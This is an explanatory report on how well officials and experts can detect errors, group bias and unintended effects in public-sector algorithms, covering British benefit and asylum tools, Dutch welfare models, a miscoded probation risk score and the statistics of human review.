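# Can public officials and domain experts detect errors, bias and unintended effects in the algorithms they use?

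## What officials are asked to notice

Public agencies use algorithms to help decide who receives a benefit, which welfare claims need a closer look, how likely an offender is to commit another crime and what an asylum caseworker reads first. An algorithm here means any computer procedure that takes in data about a person or a case and gives an official a recommendation in the form of a score, category, ranking or piece of text. In many of the more serious uses, an official then reads the file and makes the decision. Agencies present that official as the protection against the algorithm's errors, and European law builds on the same idea. Britain's benefits ministry, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), uses an algorithm to score requests for advance payments for fraud risk. *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP's public record of the tool from December 2025, calls the human decision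 the "ultimate safeguard".

An overseer is someone an agency expects to check and correct an algorithm's output. Often the overseer is the official who uses the tool. The role includes several different jobs, and a person well placed to do one may have no way to do another.

### One claim from start to finish

Anna, an invented claimant, has lost her job and applies online for an advance on her first benefit payment. She enters her date of birth, bank account, rent and address, which is a shared house from which three other people claimed in the past year. A model trained on earlier requests uses her entries to estimate a 0.83 probability of fraud. The agency's threshold is 0.80, so her request goes to an official with the label "high risk". The official sees the label but not the score, how close it was to the threshold, or that the address raised it. He reads the file, calls Anna, asks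 for her tenancy agreement, and then pays or refuses. If he pays despite the label, his decision is an override, meaning that it departs from the recommendation.

If he refuses the payment, the database will record a fraud, even if nobody has established that Anna lied. If her score had been 0.79, the agency would have paid her without checking and might never have discovered a real fraud. An agency learns outcomes only for the cases on which it acted, a problem statisticians call selective labels.

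Some real systems show officials more than this, and others show less. Employees who handle referrals from the DWP model receive no risk rating and are not told that a model made the referral. The department also mixes in control cases to guard against human bias. The advantage of this design is that officials cannot defer to a score they never see, but they also cannot notice when the score is odd, so they check only the claim. They also do not see the requests that the model lets through, some of which the department pays automatically.

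According to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to rank benefit recipients and referred the top 10 percent for investigation between 2017 and 2021. The model used 315 inputs per person, including caseworkers' subjective assessments. Because a person's rank also depended on everyone else's scores, an official could not tell from a single file, however carefully they read it, whether that person belonged in the top 10 percent.

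### Three kinds of flaw

An official can detect an error in a single case from facts about that case. Anna's tenancy agreement shows that she rents a room and has nothing to do with the earlier claims. Sometimes the cause is a mistyped figure or a software fault, but the model may also have worked as its builders intended. If its probabilities are accurate, 17 of every 100 claimants with Anna's score are honest, and she is one of the 17. The official who pays her has used a fact the model lacked to correct a wrong recommendation, without finding any defect in the model. Access to such facts is the strongest reason for having someone with subject knowledge review the model's recommendations.

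Group bias is an unjustified, systematic difference in errors or outcomes between groups of people, and detecting it requires data on many cases. Suppose Anna's agency scores 10,000 requests from shared houses and 10,000 from other homes. The model flags 400 requests from shared houses and 200 from other homes, and officials confirm 80 frauds in each group. Four in five of the flagged people in shared houses were honest, compared with three in five of those in other homes. An official who handles thirty flagged requests a month would see, on average, twenty from shared houses and ten from other homes, with four frauds in each group. Chance could easily produce or hide such a difference in so few cases. The official also never sees the 19,400 requests that the model did not flag, so he cannot work out how often it flags either group.

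Living in a shared house may be a proxy variable, meaning that it partly stands in for a trait protected by discrimination law without being one itself. The glossary of Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) gives the example of a postal code, which can correlate with nationality or ethnicity. Deleting the sensitive field from the data therefore does not rule out discrimination.

The DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment of the British tool, shows that even a department that holds all the records may be unable to test for many kinds of bias. Analysts compared how often the model flagged each group with how often officials then refused the flagged requests. The model flagged some age groups more often than people aged 35 to 44, but those flags were less often correct, and the department decided to retrain it. Age was the only protected trait the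 analysts could test, because too few of the flagged claimants had answered the optional equality questions to reach the department's threshold of 70 percent.

The DWP analysts count a referral as correct when the official refuses payment, so they judge the model by the decisions of the officials who oversee it. If officials were harsher towards one group, the model would look more accurate for that group than it was. Hiding the risk rating from officials removes one source of such error, but they still read the claimant's details. The figures also do not show whether a measured difference is unjustified. The department argues that fraud risk varies between types of claim, so some disparity is to be expected.

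An unintended effect is a consequence of using the system that nobody aimed for. To find one, somebody has to compare outcomes over time, or between people the system scored and people it did not. For example, the DWP analysts found that honest claimants flagged by the model waited a median of one day longer for their money than claimants whom no fraud control had picked out. The official who approves Anna's payment on Thursday has no particular reason to know that she would otherwise have received it on Wednesday.

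Feedback loops are harder to see and can do more damage. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly with the help of a risk model. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) describes the model as self-learning and blames this for a loop in which it flagged non-Dutch nationals more often than Dutch ones. Rotterdam also used the results of recent investigations when it rebuilt its model each year, according to the municipality's *Reexamining benefit recipients*, an entry in the Dutch public register of algorithms. When investigators visit the people such a model selects, they find some irregularities among them and none among people they never visit. Next year's model learns from these findings, and each year's cases seem to the investigators to confirm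 that the model is right.

Random checks can interrupt this. DWP mixes in randomly chosen control cases, so it also learns from officials' findings about people the model would have passed. The department compared the cases the model selected with these controls to estimate that the model finds fraud about three times as well as an untargeted check.

### From noticing to repair

People often use "oversight" for four separate steps: noticing that an output looks wrong, diagnosing why, correcting the case, and correcting the system. Anna's official can notice the problem and correct her case on his own, without diagnosing the cause. But if he pays her and tells nobody, the next tenant of the house will end up in the same queue.

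The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, piloted AI tools from May to December 2024, including one that summarises asylum interviews (*Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process*, 2025). Technical specialists read every summary before a caseworker could use it and withdrew 9 percent as inaccurate or incomplete. Those cases went ahead in the ordinary way, but the errors did not lead to changes in the tool. Caseworkers also noticed that the summaries gave no references to the transcript. The designers had left references out to keep the pilot technically simple, and caseworkers could not add them.

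The tool went live in April 2026. A member of Parliament asked how the Home Office would keep faulty summaries from reaching caseworkers. The ministry's reply, *Asylum* (2026), cites the rule that decision-makers must read all the evidence, and regular quality checks on interviews and decisions. It mentions no specialist who reads each summary first. For a second tool, which searches policy documents on asylum seekers' home countries, the ministry had opened an inbox where staff could report errors for repair, though this works only if the person who reads the reports can have the system changed. Similar arrangements for the summaries were still "being set out".

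### Who can see what

The people involved with an algorithm have different evidence of its errors and effects. The table shows who usually has which evidence, though in a small agency one person may fill two of these roles.

| Person | Sees | Usually does not see | Can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front-line user, such as a caseworker | The file, the claimant, and the recommendation or a bare referral | Cases that the algorithm passed over; patterns across offices | The decision in the case |
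| Subject specialist, such as a benefits lawyer | Whether a rule or a summary fits the law and the field | Everyday cases, unless somebody sends a sample | Rules and guidance, through advice |
| Manager or data team | Totals, error rates, differences between groups | Facts that nobody entered, such as what a claimant said on the phone | The threshold, the model, or whether the agency uses it at all |
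| Outside inspector, such as an ombudsman or auditor | Complaints, and the documents that the agency provides | Daily use between visits | Little directly; some can issue orders, others only press |

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly divides oversight by how far the human is from individual decisions. A human in the loop approves each decision, a human on the loop monitors the system and steps in on exceptions, and a human over the loop sets objectives and reviews overall performance. A human over the loop can oversee many decisions but notices harm to individuals late. The book's test for responsibility is whether the system's behaviour can be traced to a human who understood it and could influence it. A manager who has the title but can neither understand nor change the system fails this test.

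Some knowledge of an algorithm is also lost as it passes between the people responsible for it. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines a tool that helps caseworkers in a Dutch city decide who is eligible for welfare. An outside contractor built the tool and legal experts validated it. A "product owner" inside the municipality manages its upkeep and passes documentation to the staff who assess risks and maintain the city's public register of algorithms. When the researchers brought municipal staff together with ombudsmen and civil society organisations, the participants helped to identify hazards that the register entry alone did not show, including wrongful denial of benefits, declining performance and decisions that citizens could not contest. Only eight people took part, so the exercise shows what outsiders can add but provides little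 evidence of how often such hazards lead to harm.

Outside reviewers depend on the access they are given. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which watches over the rights of EU citizens in Britain after Brexit, looked into claims that the DWP model disadvantaged certain nationalities. The IMA reports in *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) that the department showed it classified information, partly during a visit, which satisfied it that nationality "or similar" is not a risk factor in the model. It could not publish the details, so nobody else can check its reasoning. The department's own analysts had found that the model flagged non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals. Both findings can be true, because other features of a claim may correlate with nationality.

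### What the checker is up against

What people can check depends on how the algorithm works. The Dutch welfare tool is a rule-based system, meaning its builders wrote the legal conditions into software as a chain of if-then rules. A checker can ask whether the rules match the law and whether the facts match the person, and with enough patience can trace a result back to the rule that produced it. A simple statistical score adds up points for a few factors, such as age and past convictions. Its arithmetic is easy to repeat, but the result is a likelihood, so finding one honest claimant with a high risk score doesn't show that the score was wrong.

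In machine learning, software derives the weights from past cases instead of having people set them. The model may use hundreds of inputs that interact, and even an engineer with full access may struggle to explain why Anna scored 0.83. Such a model is the standard example of a black box, a system whose workings its user cannot inspect. Complexity is only one reason a system can be a black box. DWP keeps its model's inputs and architecture secret, and Amnesty International reports that in the Dutch childcare case, the civil servant who reviewed a flagged family received no information on why the score was high.

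A published formula can be as opaque as a secret one to officials who have never read it. The Dutch probation service uses risk scores whose workings are public and relatively simple. Yet the Dutch justice inspectorate found in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026) ("High-risk use of algorithms") that staff had not learned enough about the main score to judge when its result was less reliable.

Language models generate text instead of a score, so officials have to notice when a fluent paragraph contains a false statement or leaves out a true one. In *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing with a co-author from the campaign organisation Open Rights Group, Alsherif and Deen (2026) stress that both Home Office tools write new text instead of retrieving existing passages, and so can drop facts that matter to a claim. A caseworker can catch an invented detail by looking it up, but to catch an omission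 she has to know the transcript, which may run to 50 pages or more. In the 2024 pilot, the summaries cut the time spent reviewing transcripts by 23 minutes per case, or about a third, but checking a summary closely against the full transcript uses up some of that saving.

### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, distinguish two ways it happens: people disregard information that contradicts the machine, or they never search for it properly. Anna's official might have her tenancy agreement and refuse her anyway, or he might not ask for it. Giving him better evidence would help only in the second case. Psychologists first documented the tendency in fields such as aviation, and they attributed it to a belief that machines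 are superior and a reluctance to do demanding mental work.

Researchers who study automation bias do not all measure the same thing. In their experiments with Dutch citizens and civil servants, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested whether people were more willing to follow an algorithm than to follow a human expert who gave the same advice. By that measure, an official who accepts all advice from both sources shows no automation bias, even though he would miss every wrong score.

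Officials can also distrust an algorithm without good reason. In experiments from the 2010s, people who saw an algorithm make a mistake lost confidence in it faster than in a human who made a similar one. An official who noticed the model's error in Anna's case may start to ignore the model when it is right. Counting her overrides will not show whether they come from good judgement or irritation. To find out, the agency has to establish the right answer both in cases where she disagreed with the model and in cases where she agreed.

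## A faulty risk score in Dutch probation

In 2023 and 2024, Dutch probation officers disagreed with their main risk score in more than one case in five. Nobody had then established whether the software was calculating the score correctly. In *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, the Dutch justice inspectorate compared the program code with the published formula and found that the score had been wrong since 2018, when the probation service began using it.

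### From questionnaire to courtroom

The three Dutch probation organisations advise prosecutors, judges and the prison service on how likely a suspect or offender is to commit another crime, and on which conditions, such as treatment or a ban from certain places, would reduce that risk. A probation officer interviews the person, collects records and works through a questionnaire on nine areas of life, including housing, money and addiction. The last step before the officer reaches a conclusion is a score from the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool (OxRec).

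The officer enters thirteen characteristics, including age, sex, length of detention, income, drug misuse and a score for the person's neighbourhood. OxRec estimates the chance of any new offence, and of a violent one, within one year and within two. For any new offence, a chance below 30 percent counts as low risk, 30 to 50 percent as medium and above 50 percent as high. For a violent offence, the cutoffs are 10 and 30 percent.

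The software copies the percentages and categories into the officer's report, which goes to the court. Officers may depart from the score if they give reasons, and the judge decides on the sentence. The inspectors found 97 published judgments that mention OxRec, but Dutch courts publish only some of their judgments. The inspectors did not examine how much the score changed the officers' advice or the sentences.

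Researchers at Oxford University built OxRec in 2016 from the records of 37,100 Swedish prisoners. The software adds up a weight for each of a person's characteristics, and a formula turns the total into a percentage chance of reoffending. For violent reoffending, being a woman takes 1.364 off the total and drug misuse adds 0.4117. Before adopting OxRec, the Dutch probation service had the developers test it on data about 15,401 Dutch people. The model predicted far too much reoffending, so the developers lowered everyone's predicted chance by the same factor and kept the Swedish weights.

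### What was wrong

The inspectors found three faults in the software that the probation service had built from this model. The most serious was that the software swapped OxRec's two formulas, using the one for people who have been detained on people who have not, and vice versa. Detained people's scores were therefore too low, and everyone else's were too high.

The second fault was that the software treated people detained for less than six months as not detained. Because of the swap, it then gave them the formula for detained people, which was the right one. Repairing only the swap would therefore have given this group the wrong formula.

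The third fault was a wrong weight for drug misuse in the calculation for general reoffending. The published weight is 0.571, but the software used 0.512. In a model of this type, the correct weight multiplies a person's rate of reoffending by about 1.77 and the wrong one by about 1.67. The difference is small, but a drug user whose chance of reoffending should have been 51 percent would get just under 50 percent and drop from high risk to medium.

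The service's adaptation of the model caused a further problem. The original OxRec also includes severe mental illness, such as psychosis, as a factor that raises the score. The Dutch test data contained no information on this, so the developers left it out, and the Dutch version scores everyone as if they had no such illness. An officer who knows that a client has psychosis has nowhere to enter it. The form does cover mental health problems in general, which may have made the gap harder to notice.

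Officers also answered several questions using definitions that differed from those in the Swedish data used to train the model. In that data, having a job meant at least four hours of paid work a month, whereas the Dutch service also counts volunteering and caring for one's children. Definitions differed for eleven of the thirteen characteristics.

### How many scores were wrong

To estimate the effect, the inspectorate generated every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million. It calculated the risk percentage for each combination twice, once with the correct formulas and weights and once as the probation software did. The two percentages always differed, though often by too little to change the risk category.

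| Result of the simulation | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Correct category | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Category too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Category too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| Average size of an underestimate | 4.9 points | 1 point |
| Average size of an overestimate | 6.2 points | 0.8 points |

The errors for violence were smaller because the two swapped formulas differ less there.

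For general reoffending, about 21 percent of the combinations ended up in the wrong category. The share of people placed in the wrong category could differ, because the method, set out in Appendix B of the inspectorate's report, counts every combination once and does not weight them by how often they occur among real cases. A common profile, such as a young man with earlier convictions and a drug problem, counts as much as one that no officer has ever entered.

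This can distort the result considerably. Severe mental illness is a yes-or-no question, so half of the combinations describe someone with a severe mental illness, surely a much larger share than in any real caseload. Length of detention has four options, three of which cover six months or more. If the four occur equally often, three quarters of the combinations describe people whose scores the swap lowered. But the probation service also advises on suspects and on offenders who were never detained, and the swap raised their scores. Scores that were too high may therefore have been more common among real clients than in the table.

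Part of the 21 percent comes from how the Dutch service adapted the model, and would remain if programmers repaired all three software faults. The inspectorate's "correct" result uses the original model, which includes severe mental illness and migration background. The service deliberately left out migration background because using it would have breached the constitutional ban on discrimination. Instead, it gives everyone 30.75 percent of the factor's weight, because 30.75 percent of the Swedish prisoners had a migration background. The inspectorate objects to this method, since removing a factor properly means retraining the model so that all the other weights adjust.

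The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), the justice ministry's formal response to parliament, omits these qualifications. In it, the state secretary attributed the 21 percent to the software faults alone and described it as a share of cases. The simulation does show that the faults were large enough to change many people's risk category, but nobody has established how many people's categories changed or in which direction.

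### Why daily use did not expose the faults

The service used OxRec about 43,500 times a year, but this gave officers very little information about whether the scores were right. One client's outcome cannot show that a probability is wrong, and even a large caseload would have helped little. Suppose an officer had 100 clients who were scored at 35 percent but should have been scored at 40. About 40 of them would reoffend instead of 35, a difference that chance alone could easily produce. In practice officers could not make even this comparison, because they often never learn whether a client has reoffended.

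OxRec's weights are public, but the probation software does not display them, so officers cannot see which answers pushed a score up. The service's three tools for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences do show the points for each answer. Seeing OxRec's weights would have helped officers explain an odd score, but someone would still have had to compare the drug weight with the published article to discover that it was wrong.

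The order of the steps made independent judgement harder. Officers saw the OxRec result after gathering their information, and the software then immediately prompted them for their final judgement. The inspectorate warns of anchoring, the tendency of people to shift their own estimate towards a number they have just seen. An officer who agreed with the score also had less to explain than one who disagreed.

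Officers received conflicting training on how far to trust OxRec. The written material stated that OxRec supplements an officer's judgement and that officers may depart from it. But a training podcast told them that their own judgement was as reliable as a coin toss. It also suggested that officers who judged a risk to be medium when OxRec rated it low could check whether the percentage was only a point or two below the threshold for medium, and take that into account. In the inspectorate's simulation, the faults changed the percentage for general reoffending by about five points on average, so a gap of one or two points meant little.

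The probation service wanted a score to keep officers from relying on gut feeling, and it cites research in which officers gave better advice with a structured instrument than with their expertise alone. But OxRec was only modestly better than a coin toss. A common measure of such tools is the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not reoffend. A coin toss gets 0.5 and a perfect tool gets 1. OxRec reached 0.75 in Sweden and 0.68 in the Dutch test, which the inspectorate classes as limited. The 0.68 describes the developers' model, and nobody measured how well the faulty software predicted reoffending.

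The service never repeated the developers' test after 2018 and had too few software tests to catch the swap, although working out a few examples by hand from the published formula could have revealed it. Nobody was responsible for the score as a whole. The three organisations each had some of the expertise and gave advice on the algorithms only when a question came up. Arjen Schmidt of the inspectorate, quoted in Waarmaarraar's *Kans op herhaling criminelen jarenlang verkeerd berekend door reclassering*, likewise attributes the long delay to the absence of checks and a lack of expertise in the organisation.

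### What the agreement rate can show

Officers' final judgements matched OxRec's in 78 percent of cases in 2023 and 2024. This figure alone is not evidence of automation bias, because it does not measure how much the score influenced officers. The records show a match both when an officer considered a client a medium risk before OxRec gave the same rating, and when she first thought the risk was low but changed her mind on seeing the score. To tell these cases apart, the service would have needed to record officers' judgements before they saw the score.

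The other 22 percent are just as hard to interpret, because nobody has compared the overrides with corrected scores. It is a coincidence that the share of judgements that matched (78 percent) is close to the share of simulated categories that were correct (78.8 percent), since the first figure counts real cases and the second counts combinations of answers.

In 2021, researchers at VU Amsterdam tried to estimate the score's influence statistically. According to the inspectorate's summary, OxRec and criminal history had the most influence on officers' final judgement of general reoffending, though the researchers did not consider the score decisive. For violent reoffending, the score was the most important factor. However, a strong statistical link is weaker evidence of influence than it appears, because officers' judgements and OxRec scores are based on many of the same facts.

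The inspectors also interviewed five probation officers, who said that OxRec counted as much as their own assessment, left them with less to think through and justify, and sometimes decided doubtful cases. Some added that they still had to justify their assessment in full and could depart from the score. These accounts make it plausible that OxRec influenced some judgements. But five interviews are too few to show how often this happened across three organisations, and officers may not know how much a score has influenced them.

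### The warning of 2020

Gijs van Dijck, a law professor outside the service, had raised a different problem years earlier. He argued in a Dutch legal journal in 2020 that OxRec's neighbourhood score could lead to ethnic profiling. People with a migration background are concentrated in certain neighbourhoods, so the score could act as a proxy for ethnicity even though the service had removed migration background as a variable.

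In an article written with one of OxRec's developers, the service replied that the Dutch version does not ask about ethnicity. The responsible minister told parliament that the neighbourhood score selected people by socio-economic status, not by race or origin. The inspectorate notes that neither explained why the neighbourhood score would not be a proxy for ethnicity.

The reply also put the average effect of the neighbourhood score on the predicted chance at 0 to 2 percent. This suggests that any harm is small, but it also weakens the service's position. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights classes both neighbourhood score and income as likely proxies for race or nationality in its framework, and accepts such factors only under strict conditions, one of which is that they substantially improve the prediction. A factor with almost no effect can hardly do that. The service had not tested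 how well OxRec would work without either factor.

There is a serious argument for keeping neighbourhood and income in the risk score. In *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris* (Coenradie and Van Bruggen, 2026), a member of parliament asked whether the service would drop proven risk factors for fear of supposed discrimination. State secretary Van Bruggen agreed that both factors are statistically related to reoffending and that ignoring such factors could make predictions less realistic. The service will remove them only if it finds that they lead to unjustified differences. This test is reasonable, but the service could have done it in 2020. According to the inspectorate, the service took no steps to measure, prevent or reduce possible discrimination in the five years after Van Dijck's article. The inspectorate did not measure differences between ethnic groups either,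 so it is still unknown whether OxRec treated them unequally.

A proper response to Van Dijck might also have exposed the software faults. An analyst would have had to calculate risks with and without the neighbourhood score to find out what it contributed. If the analyst had used the published formula and then compared the results with the service's figures, they would probably have noticed that the two did not match.

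### Discovery and pause

The concerns about discrimination came up in the inspectorate's preliminary inquiry and helped lead it to choose probation for its first investigation of algorithms. Between January and October 2025, inspectors read the source code and design documents, interviewed IT staff, and compared what they found with the scientific publications on OxRec. The version history showed that the faults had been there from the start. This work required access to the code and someone able to read it, but not case files or data on who had reoffended.

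The inspectorate told the directors of the three organisations about its first findings in July 2025. Programmers corrected the swapped formulas that autumn. In its letter, the ministry mentions "some adjustments" to the software but does not specify whether they included the six-month rule. That rule had been harmless only while the formulas were swapped. The service kept using OxRec until 12 February 2026, when it paused the score and the ministry sent the inspectorate's report to parliament.

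The probation service kept using the score for seven months after it was known to be faulty. In *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris* (Struijs and Van Bruggen, 2026), Van Bruggen explained that the pause affected the daily work of many officers, and that the service could not responsibly pause the score sooner because it first had to agree on new ways of working. During the pause, officers assess the risk of reoffending with the questionnaire and their own judgement, and a colleague may review the result. The three tools for sexual offences remain in use because the inspectors found no faults in their software.

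Van Bruggen also told parliament that nobody can establish afterwards whether the faults led to different advice, because an officer's judgement cannot be reconstructed. That is true of the advice, but the service could probably still recalculate old scores with the right formulas and find the people whose category was wrong. The inspectorate points out that the service could have used the data it has collected since 2018 to retrain OxRec, and if those records are good enough for retraining, they are probably good enough for recalculating scores. The new scores would still leave out severe mental illnesses. Van Bruggen answered no when asked whether anyone had demonstrably received a heavier sentence than they should have because of an algorithm's estimate, but his answer offers little reassurance as long as nobody has recalculated the scores.

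The service intends to use OxRec again once it has made all the improvements. It has promised that before then it will check all the software, investigate the neighbourhood and income factors, and examine whether the EU's AI Act applies to the score. In March 2026, Van Bruggen expected to update parliament in the autumn.

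## Catching a wrong recommendation in a single case

Without knowing which scores were wrong, nobody could say how many of the Dutch probation officers' overrides were improvements. Experiments avoid this problem because the researchers decide in advance which recommendations will be wrong. They show people both right and wrong recommendations and record how people respond to each kind.

### Catches and false alarms

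Two rates describe how an overseer treats recommendations. The catch rate, H, is the share of wrong recommendations she rejects. The false alarm rate, F, is the share of right recommendations she rejects. An overseer who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate, so neither rate is very informative without the other.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a faint signal from noise, turns these two rates into a measure of skill and a measure of caution. It assumes that every case leaves the overseer with some amount of doubt about the recommendation. Wrong recommendations raise more doubt on average, but the two ranges overlap, and she overrides whenever her doubt passes a certain threshold. If doubt follows a bell curve of the same width for right and wrong recommendations, then:

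- sensitivity is d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- the criterion is c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z converts a share into standard deviations on the bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Sensitivity is the distance between the two curves. When sensitivity is zero, the overseer rejects right and wrong recommendations equally often, which means she cannot tell them apart. The criterion is the position of her threshold, and a positive value means she leans towards accepting.

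An overseer who catches 60 percent of wrong recommendations and rejects 10 percent of right ones has a sensitivity of 0.25 + 1.28 = 1.53 and a criterion of 0.51. She can clearly tell good advice from bad, and she leans toward accepting recommendations. Suppose she reviews 1,000 yes-or-no decisions in which the algorithm is wrong 5 percent of the time. She rejects 30 of the 50 wrong recommendations and, because there are only two possible answers, corrects all 30. But she also rejects 95 of the 950 right ones, which makes those decisions wrong. Together with the 20 errors she missed, that makes 115 wrong decisions, compared with 50 if she had accepted every recommendation.

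The general condition follows from the same sum. If p is the share of recommendations that are wrong, the overseer corrects p × H of all cases and spoils (1 − p) × F of them. She reduces the number of errors only if

H / F > (1 − p) / p

When 5 percent of recommendations are wrong, the right-hand side is 0.95 / 0.05 = 19, while her ratio is 0.60 / 0.10 = 6. If she still caught 60 percent of the wrong recommendations, she would have to cut her false alarm rate from 10 percent to about 3 percent to break even. When 1 percent are wrong, the required ratio is 99, so the more accurate the algorithm is, the harder it is for the person checking it to improve the results.

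This arithmetic treats all errors as equally harmful, but often they are not. Refusing an advance to an honest claimant who has no money for food may do far more harm than paying a dishonest one. If each error the overseer corrects is five times as harmful as each one she creates, the required ratio falls from 19 to 3.8, and she does more good than harm. An agency therefore needs to decide how much worse one kind of mistake is than the other before it can judge its overseers.

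*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, distinguishes error detection from synergy, a more demanding goal in which a person and an AI system together do better than either would alone. The overseer in the example detects errors, but when all errors count equally, the algorithm would do better without her.

### Why rare errors are harder to catch

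She could improve her results by overriding less often. Under the same assumptions, the fewest errors remain when she sets her threshold so that c × d′ equals the natural logarithm of (1 − p) / p. The table shows what an overseer with a sensitivity of 1.53 can achieve at this threshold.

| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Ratio H / F needed to break even | Best catch rate | False alarm rate that goes with it | Errors per 1,000 cases, without and with her |
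|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 78% | 22% | 500 → 221 |
| 20% | 4 | 45% | 4.7% | 200 → 149 |
| 10% | 9 | 25% | 1.4% | 100 → 87 |
| 5% | 19 | 12.5% | 0.4% | 50 → 47 |

When half the advice is wrong, the reviewer removes more than half of the errors. When only 5 percent is wrong, she does best by letting seven out of eight errors pass, because acting on weaker doubts would introduce more errors than it corrected. A low catch rate may therefore be a sensible response to an algorithm that is usually right, and doesn't prove laziness or blind trust.

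If 5 percent of recommendations are wrong, she would need a sensitivity of about 2.8 to halve the errors. She would then catch 64 percent of wrong recommendations, hardly more than at the start, but would reject only 0.7 percent of right ones. To reach that sensitivity she needs better evidence, such as Anna's tenancy agreement, because being more suspicious cannot raise it.

Officials can also miss errors because they get used to the algorithm being right. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), a study of people supervising a programming agent, reviews older research in which people monitored automation less closely the more reliable it was. When errors are rare, people also get little practice at spotting them. If an official handles thirty cases a month and 5 percent of the recommendations are wrong, she encounters eighteen errors a year, and usually nobody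 tells her afterwards which they were.

### Immigration cases with half the advice wrong

Janssen, Hartog and colleagues (2020), in *Will Algorithms Blind People?*, asked people to grant or refuse asylum requests and residence permits. They based the cases on public information from the Dutch immigration service, which has used automated decision-making since 2010. They kept only cases with an undisputed outcome, so that every case had a right answer. Participants received the relevant law and took between 20 and 75 minutes to decide 30 cases.

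The experiment compared three situations. In the first, participants had no advice. In the second, they saw a suggestion from a set of if-then rules and could look up the rules and the data behind it. In the third, the suggestion came from a machine-learning model, which showed its certainty as a percentage but gave no reasons. Half of the suggestions were wrong. Some errors came from the methods themselves, since the rules did not cover every exception and the model was trained partly on faulty examples. The researchers added others by entering wrong data or using rules that did not suit the case.

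Participants made the following average numbers of correct decisions out of 30:

| Participants | No advice | Machine learning | Visible rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without experience | 21.20 | 23.13 | 24.33 |
| With experience | 25.20 | 26.17 | 27.27 |
| All | 23.20 | 24.65 | 25.80 |

The study does not report what share of the wrong suggestions participants caught, but the average scores imply a minimum. Participants saw 15 right and 15 wrong suggestions. If they accepted every right one, an average of 24.65 correct decisions means they caught 9.65 of the 15 wrong ones, or about 64 percent. For visible rules, the same calculation gives 10.80 out of 15, or 72 percent. If participants also rejected some right suggestions, they must have caught more of the wrong ones to reach the same averages.

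These are high catch rates, but they come from a setting where half the suggestions were wrong, so anyone who can tell good suggestions from bad at all will improve on the algorithm. If only 5 percent of suggestions were wrong, the same people would improve on it only if they rejected fewer than about 4 percent of the right ones. The published averages don't show whether they rejected that few.

It is also odd that the advice helped. In a yes-or-no decision, a suggestion that is right half the time is no more accurate than a coin toss, and participants who copied every suggestion would have scored 15. The improvement over 23.20 must have come from something other than the suggested answers. Participants may have remembered what the law required when they saw the rules on the screen, or become more careful when a prediction had low certainty. Perhaps any suggestion, even a bad one, made them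 look at the case again.

Almost all participants were students in master's programmes that prepare people for government work, because the researchers could not find enough officials. The civil servants who took part had similar results, but there were too few of them for a statistical comparison. "Experienced" largely meant having applied for a Dutch visa or residence permit, so the researchers put international students in this group. The gap between the two groups therefore reflects familiarity with the procedure as an applicant more than professional expertise. Several people also gave up because the task took too long, and they may have been the least careful participants.

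The published statistics overstate the strength of the evidence for these differences. An analysis of variance divides the differences between groups by a measure of chance variation. Janssen and colleagues report ratios of 421 for experience and 86 for the type of support. They divided by the interaction term, which measures whether experience mattered more in one situation than in another. Researchers using this design usually divide by the variation among participants within each group, which would give ratios of about 60 and 12.

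If the 180 results came from 180 people, both ratios would be far too large to be due to chance. But the description of the experiment suggests that the same participants may have worked in all three situations. If they did, the results are not independent and the test is the wrong one. Even with 180 separate people, the difference of 1.15 decisions between visible rules and machine learning would be only about 2.2 times its standard error.

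No single case misled most of the participants, and the researchers recommend having more than one person check each decision. Whether this helps depends on how their judgements are combined. Suppose two overseers make unrelated mistakes, and each catches 60 percent of wrong recommendations and rejects 10 percent of right ones. If one objection is enough for an override, together they catch 84 percent of wrong recommendations but reject 19 percent of right ones, so the ratio of the two rates falls from 6 to 4.4. If both must object, they catch only 36 percent but reject just 1 percent of right recommendations, and the ratio rises to 36. If 5 percent of recommendations are wrong, requiring both to object would reduce the errors from 50 to about 42 per 1,000. Two colleagues who read the same file will often make the same mistake, so the real benefit would be smaller.

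### When the file contradicts the score

In three Dutch experiments, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc showed participants information that conflicted with a prediction, whereas Janssen's participants had to discover for themselves that a suggestion did not fit the case. Participants played school board members choosing which of three new teachers would not get a permanent contract. For each teacher, they saw a personnel officer's short written assessment and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted how well the teacher would perform. Some participants read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores, the others that consultants had, and both groups read that the scores were 95 percent accurate. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written assessment, so participants had to decide which source to believe.

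| Experiment | Participants | Dismissed the teacher with the lowest score, if from an algorithm | The same, if from consultants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens, February 2020 | 605 | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Citizens, March 2020 | 904 | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| Civil servants, February 2021 | 1,345 | 4.8% | 8.6% |

The first two experiments found no sign that people defer more to an algorithm than to human experts. Together they were large enough that they would probably have detected a difference of about five percentage points. In the third, civil servants followed the algorithm less often than they followed the consultants, a statistically significant difference.

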